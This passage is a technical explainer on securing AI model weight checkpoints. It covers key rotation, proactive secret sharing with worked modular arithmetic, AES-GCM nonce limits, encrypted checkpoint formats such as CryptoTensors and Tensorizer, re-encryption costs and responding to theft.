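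After the developer creates K′, anyone with K can still open the old wrapped keys, so the developer has to delete those, including the copies in backups, and then destroy K. If the developer destroys K too early, any checkpoint still wrapped only under K, such as one on an offline drive, becomes unreadable. Vault keeps old versions of a key available until an administrator retires them, much as ICANN kept the old DNS root key in reserve during its rollover. The developer needs a list of every wrapped key and should open a sample under K′ before destroying anything.

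A developer that rotates keys regularly also has to decide whether to rewrap old data keys under the newest wrapping key, which key-management policies often don't address. If it rewraps them all, a thief who steals that one key can open the whole archive. Leaving each quarter's checkpoints under that quarter's key limits each stolen key to one quarter, but the developer then has to preserve 40 wrapping keys over ten years. Separate keys seem worth the trouble for checkpoints that nobody expects to open often.

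### Refreshing shares

A threshold of three protects K from a thief who can obtain only two shares. Over a decade, though, a thief might copy one share from a stolen laptop, wait four years, and bribe two other holders. Amir Herzberg and three co-authors, including Krawczyk, addressed this in 1995 with proactive secret sharing. They divided time into periods and assumed an adversary who moves from holder to holder and can compromise fewer than t of them in any one period. The holders replace their shares at the end of each period, so the thief has to start collecting again.

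The method adds a random polynomial whose value at zero is zero. In the modulo-17 example, the secret was 13 and the shares were 8, 7, 10, 0 and 11. Adding 3x + 5x² gives:

| Holder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 8 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Value of 3x + 5x² | 8 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| New share | 16 | 16 | 13 | 7 | 15 |

Holders 1, 2 and 5 recover the secret with the same weights as before. The sum 11 × 16 + 4 × 16 + 3 × 15 is 285, which is 13 modulo 17. If a thief combines holder 1's old share with the new shares of holders 2 and 5, the sum is 11 × 8 + 4 × 16 + 3 × 15 = 197, which is 10 modulo 17. The three shares come from two different curves, so the thief learns nothing useful about the secret from them.

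The holders can create 3x + 5x² jointly, without a dealer. As in distributed key generation, each holder contributes a polynomial, but here the constant term is zero and each holder adds the points it receives to its old share. As long as one holder keeps its polynomial secret, fewer than three conspirators cannot connect the old shares with the new ones.

Feldman's commitments let the holders check that nobody has changed K during the refresh. A polynomial with a zero constant term has a first commitment of g⁰ = 1, so the holders reject any contribution whose first commitment is not 1. In the example, the commitments change from 30, 93 and 64 to 30, 30 and 72. The first, which commits to the secret, stays at 30. In threshold ElGamal, the public key therefore stays the same too, and the training cluster can keep wrapping data keys as before.

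If a thief has a 1% chance each year of obtaining any given share, as assumed earlier, then without a refresh the thief has a 1 in 133 chance of having three of five shares after ten years, because stolen shares accumulate. A yearly refresh reduces that chance to about 1 in 10,000. However, adding the earlier 0.1% yearly chance of a common-cause failure brings the ten-year risk to 1.7% without refreshing and 1.0% with it, so a developer whose holders all use the same software should fix that first.

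Refreshing also assumes that the thief has lost access to the compromised devices. A thief who is still inside holder 1's computer during the refresh receives the new share. The holders should therefore rebuild or replace their devices first.

A holder who has lost a share can get it back without anyone reassembling K. Suppose holder 5 has lost the new share, 15. Holders 1, 2 and 3 jointly create a random polynomial that is zero at x = 5, such as 7 + 4x + 3x². Its values for them are 14, 10 and 12. They add these to their own shares, 16, 16 and 13, and send holder 5 the results, which are 13, 9 and 8 modulo 17. These lie on a disguised curve that matches the real one only at x = 5. The interpolation weights for that point are 3, 9 and 6, so holder 5 computes 3 × 13 + 9 × 9 + 6 × 8 = 168, which is 15 modulo 17. If holder 5 tries to compute the secret from the disguised curve, the result is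 3 instead of 13.

### An interrupted refresh

A refresh can lock out the owners if it stops halfway. Suppose the network fails after three of five holders have switched to new shares and erased their old ones, while the other two still have only old shares. The three new shares can recover K if the threshold is three, but if it is four, neither group has enough shares and K is lost. In 2020 Jean-Philippe Aumasson and Omer Shlomovits described a flaw of this kind in a library for cryptocurrency wallets. A dishonest participant could make some of the others accept a refresh while the rest rejected it, then demand a ransom.

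The remedy is to keep both the old and new shares until every holder has confirmed receipt and a quorum has decrypted a test file with the new ones, and only then to erase the old ones. This is slow when holders keep their shares on paper in bank vaults, because each refresh means trips to five vaults. These holders can probably manage a refresh once a year at most, and a holder who misses it has in effect lost a share.

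### Changing the holders

When a holder leaves, the remaining holders can move the key to a new group, which may have a different size and threshold. Each member of a quorum of old holders splits their own share among the new holders, and the new holders combine the pieces with the usual weights. Suppose that holders 1, 2 and 5, whose weights are 11, 4 and 3, hand the example key to a new two-of-three group:

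| Old holder | Polynomial | To new holder 1 | To new holder 2 | To new holder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (share 16) | 16 + 2x | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 (share 16) | 16 + 5x | 4 | 9 | 14 |
| 5 (share 15) | 15 + x | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | 13 + 11x | 7 | 1 | 12 |

New holders 1 and 2 can now compute 2 × 7 − 1 = 13. Any three of the five old holders can make the change, so a holder leaving on bad terms cannot block it.

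With five officers this takes a few dozen messages. CHURP, which Sai Krishna Deepak Maram and colleagues published in 2019, is meant for much larger groups whose members change constantly, such as the computers that run a blockchain. During the changeover, a thief might control two old holders and two new ones, giving the thief four shares when only three are needed. CHURP temporarily raises the number required, in this case to five, and lowers it again once the new group is in place. It also reduces the traffic, which in the normal case then grows with the square of the group's size. Later protocols, including one that Thomas Yurek and colleagues published in 2023, drop the assumption that messages arrive within a known time. An AI developer doesn't need CHURP or these later protocols if it has only a handful of holders who can join the same video call.

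The developer does need holders to erase their old shares reliably. The shares 8, 7 and 11 will always give 13, however often the holders refresh, because refreshing does not change K. A former holder who kept one share needs two more from the same set, and may find them in old laptop backups. Flash drives make erasure harder because they can retain data after a program has tried to overwrite it. Holders can reduce the risk by keeping each share encrypted under a key in a secure chip and destroying that key after the refresh. If the developer suspects that three shares from one set still exist, it should replace K and rewrap the data keys, which for a few hundred checkpoints may be less work than tracing old backups.

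### Re-encrypting a 14-terabyte checkpoint

Re-encryption is the only one of the three operations that takes more work for a larger model. Training software often saves 14 bytes for each weight: two for the working copy, four for a more precise copy, and eight for the optimizer's running averages. At that rate, a checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights takes up 14 terabytes.

The software has to decrypt all of it with D and encrypt it again with D′. A common rule of thumb is that one processor core handles five gigabytes a second, so each pass would take about 47 minutes. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports decrypting a block of about 300 megabytes in 0.055 seconds and encrypting it in 0.046, or 5.6 and 6.8 gigabytes a second. At those rates, both passes together would take 76 minutes. The paper does not include the processor's name or the number of cores used, so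 the agreement with the rule of thumb may be partly luck.

More cores shorten the job. Tensorizer, a program from the GPU rental company CoreWeave, stores and loads models. Its manual, *Tensor Encryption*, gives a speed of 31 GiB a second on about 26 cores, using a different cipher. At that speed, each pass over 14 terabytes would take seven minutes.

Storage is then slower than encryption. CoreWeave's *tensorizer 2.12.1* (2026) reports loading a 20-gigabyte model at about five gigabytes a second over a 40-gigabit network connection. At that speed, one machine would need 47 minutes to read the checkpoint and, if it could write as fast, another 47 to write the new one. Twenty machines would reach 100 gigabytes a second and need 140 seconds for each step, if the storage system could handle that rate. With 26 cores each, they would spend about 42 seconds on encryption.

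Re-encrypting one checkpoint takes only a few minutes. If the developer kept all 1,296 hourly checkpoints, however, it would have 18 petabytes to re-encrypt, and the same 20 machines would need more than four days. Deleting unneeded checkpoints is faster and removes them as targets.

Re-encryption also creates risks. Each machine has D, D′ and a stream of plaintext weights, so it should have the same protection as a machine that serves the model. A job that reads 14 terabytes of weights also looks like a theft, so the security team should know about it in advance. If the storage is outside an enclave whose outgoing traffic is capped at one megabyte a second, writing the new file would take 162 days, so the developer would have to put the storage inside the enclave.

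### AES-GCM's size limit and its nonce rules

Software usually encrypts large files with AES in Galois/Counter Mode (AES-GCM). For each message, it chooses an initialisation vector (IV), also called a nonce, which is normally 96 bits long and need not be secret. It joins the IV to a 32-bit counter, encrypts the combined block for each counter value to make a 16-byte pad, and XORs the pads with the data. It then computes a tag that reveals any later change to the message.

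The counter has 2³² values, and AES-GCM reserves two of them, so one message can contain at most 2³² − 2 blocks of 16 bytes. NIST's *Special Publication 800-38D*, the 2007 document that defines the mode, gives the same limit as 2³⁹ − 256 bits, just under 64 GiB. A 14-terabyte checkpoint therefore needs at least 204 segments, each with its own IV and tag.

No two segments may use the same IV under the same key. Suppose a pad contains the byte 10110010 and the software uses it to encrypt two weights, 01000001 and 01000011. The encrypted bytes are 11110011 and 11110001. A thief who XORs them gets 00000010, which is also the XOR of the two weights. If he knows one weight, he can compute the other. A company that fine-tunes a public model could expose the fine-tuned weights this way if it encrypts both the original and the fine-tuned model under the same key and IVs, since the thief can download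 the original.

If an IV repeats, an attacker can probably also work out the internal value that protects the tags, and then forge messages. NIST calls the uniqueness of IVs almost as important as the secrecy of the key. *AEAD Limits* (Günther, 2026) says that software may use each pair of key and IV only once with AES-GCM. A variant called AES-GCM-SIV tolerates limited reuse.

Training clusters are prone to this mistake because they restart often. If the software numbers its segments with a counter in memory, a crash may reset the counter to zero, and the next checkpoint will reuse the IVs of an earlier one. NIST requires certified modules to guard against repetition after a power failure. The simplest protection is to use a new data key for every checkpoint, because IVs only have to be unique under the same key.

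Random IVs are the usual alternative to a counter, but NIST then allows only 2³² messages per key, to keep an accidental repeat very unlikely. Software that cuts a 14-terabyte checkpoint into 2 MiB pieces uses 6.7 million IVs per save, so a developer that encrypted every hourly checkpoint under one data key would pass the limit in less than 27 days.

NIST is revising the document. Its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) acknowledged that users with heavy workloads considered the 2³² limit a significant problem, and listed methods that derive a new key from a longer nonce. The *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposes a wider version, wGCM, with 192-bit IVs and up to 2⁶⁴ messages per key. Its 64-bit counter could number every block of any existing checkpoint, so software would no longer have to split the file because of its size. The revision will also remove tags shorter than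 96 bits. The comment period closed on 31 July 2026 with no draft text published, so the 2007 rules still apply.

### Encrypted checkpoint formats

Developers commonly store models as Safetensors files. These files begin with a readable header that lists the model's tensors (its separate blocks of weights) and where each one starts. A program can use the header to load only the tensors it needs, but encrypting the whole file would prevent this.

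The CryptoTensors format leaves the header readable and encrypts each tensor under its own data key. A master key wraps those data keys, and the header stores the wrapped keys, IVs and tags along with a policy for releasing the master key. A digital signature covers the header, so an attacker cannot swap two tensors or loosen the policy without invalidating the signature. For a model with 32 billion weights and 707 tensors, these additions take up only 178 kilobytes.

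In Zhu and colleagues' design, the key broker sends the master key to the machine that loads the model, whereas in ordinary envelope encryption K stays in the HSM. This matters for split custody because, if a developer used one master key for all its checkpoints, a single compromised server could open every one of them. The developer should instead create a separate master key for each checkpoint, treat that key as D, and wrap it under K. Routine rewrapping then doesn't require re-encrypting the checkpoint. The paper does not cover how to protect the broker or distribute keys.

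They measured how long two widely used programs, Transformers and vLLM, took to load encrypted models:

| Weights in model | Transformers, unencrypted | Transformers, encrypted | vLLM, unencrypted | vLLM, encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.2 s | 2.7 s | 0.3 s | 2.1 s |
| 8 billion | 4.6 s | 25.6 s | 1.7 s | 27.1 s |
| 32 billion | 21.2 s | 107.7 s | 7.6 s | 111.9 s |

They put the average slowdown in vLLM at about eight times, but their own measurements range from six to 20 times and average 13. Once the model had loaded, it ran at nearly normal speed.

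These figures probably overstate how much encryption has to slow loading. The test server had an ordinary hard disk, which could not have delivered the largest model in 7.6 seconds, so the files must already have been in memory. A server that had to fetch them from a disk or a network would take longer to load the model even without encryption. Decryption itself took only 13.5% of the loading time for the 300-megabyte tensor. Copying data between buffers and converting it for Python took nearly all the rest. At the measured speed, decrypting the 32-billion-weight model would take about 12 seconds, whereas encryption added 87 seconds in Transformers.

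An open-source library based on the paper, also called CryptoTensors, has since removed one of the copies and can encrypt tensors in pieces of 2 MiB. Its source code computes each piece's IV by adding the piece's number to the tensor's starting IV, and stops with an error if the counter overflows. This is enough to keep the IVs unique because every tensor has its own key. The library also has functions for rewrapping a file's keys, but the user then has to sign the header again because the signature covers the wrapped keys.

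Tensorizer is older and faster but protects less. It also works in pieces of up to 2 MiB, which it decrypts in place on many cores while the rest of the file is still arriving. At its reported speed, Tensorizer would decrypt a two-terabyte checkpoint in about a minute, whereas loading that checkpoint on one machine would take 57 minutes at the rate Zhu and colleagues measured in vLLM. vLLM's *Loading models with CoreWeave's Tensorizer* lists encryption among the supported features.

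However, CoreWeave's *Tensorizer* warns that the program does not protect the names and shapes of tensors, or detect whether someone has reordered or cut off pieces of the file. An attacker who could write to the storage system could damage the model, though they might not be able to read it. The user must also store the data key themselves. A developer could solve most of these problems by wrapping that key under K and signing a fingerprint of the whole file.

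Zhu and colleagues suggest encrypting only part of a model to save time. In their test on the 8-billion-weight model, encrypting a random tenth of the tensors slowed saving by about 5%, compared with more than 50% for encrypting them all. Partial encryption may suit a company that has fine-tuned a few layers of a public model. It looks unwise for a frontier model, because a thief with nine tenths of the weights might be able to retrain the rest for far less than the original cost.

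### Updatable encryption

Updatable encryption lets a storage provider change the key of an encrypted file without decrypting it. The owner sends the provider a short token, which the provider uses to convert the ciphertext to the new key.

A toy version, far too weak for real use, shows the principle. It encrypts a message m at position x by adding k × x modulo 17, where k is the key. With m = 5, x = 4 and k = 3, the ciphertext is 5 + 12 = 17, or 0. To change the key to 8, the owner sends the provider the token 8 − 3 = 5. The provider, which never sees the message or either key, adds 5 × 4 = 20 to the ciphertext and stores the result, which is 3 modulo 17. Decrypting with the new key gives 3 − 8 × 4 = −29, which is 5 modulo 17, the original message.

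Real schemes replace the multiplication with a function that has the same additive property but hides its key. Such functions are much slower than AES, which is secure partly because it lacks this kind of structure. In 2020 Dan Boneh and colleagues reported a lattice-based scheme 200 times as fast as an earlier one based on elliptic curves. They also built a scheme from ordinary symmetric ciphers. It approached the speed of AES, but it allows only a fixed number of key changes, and each one slows decryption.

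Neither CryptoTensors nor Tensorizer uses updatable encryption, and a developer has little reason to want it. Rewrapping already handles routine changes of K. If D leaks, the provider still has to read and write all 14 terabytes under updatable encryption. The developer only avoids transferring the data to its own machines and briefly exposing the plaintext there, which might matter if an outside cloud provider holds the archive and the connection is slow. The token also needs protection, because in a scheme like the toy one, anyone with the old key and the token can add them to get the new key.

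### Copies that a thief already has

If a thief copied Enc(D, W) in March and the developer re-encrypts the checkpoint under D′ in April, the thief's copy still opens with D. The developer's options therefore depend on what the thief has. If he has D but not the encrypted checkpoint, re-encrypting it and deleting every old version makes his key useless. If he has the checkpoint but not D, re-encrypting doesn't help, and the developer should destroy D and every wrapping key that can unwrap a surviving copy of it. If he has both, he has the model, and the developer can still protect later checkpoints and warn anyone the theft might harm.

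A developer can tell these situations apart only if it has logged both who read the encrypted files and who used the keys. Many organisations monitor the HSM closely but treat encrypted storage as safe to ignore. A thief who copies two terabytes of ciphertext from a neglected backup server can wait years to obtain the key, and a log of that copying may be the only warning the developer gets in time to destroy D.
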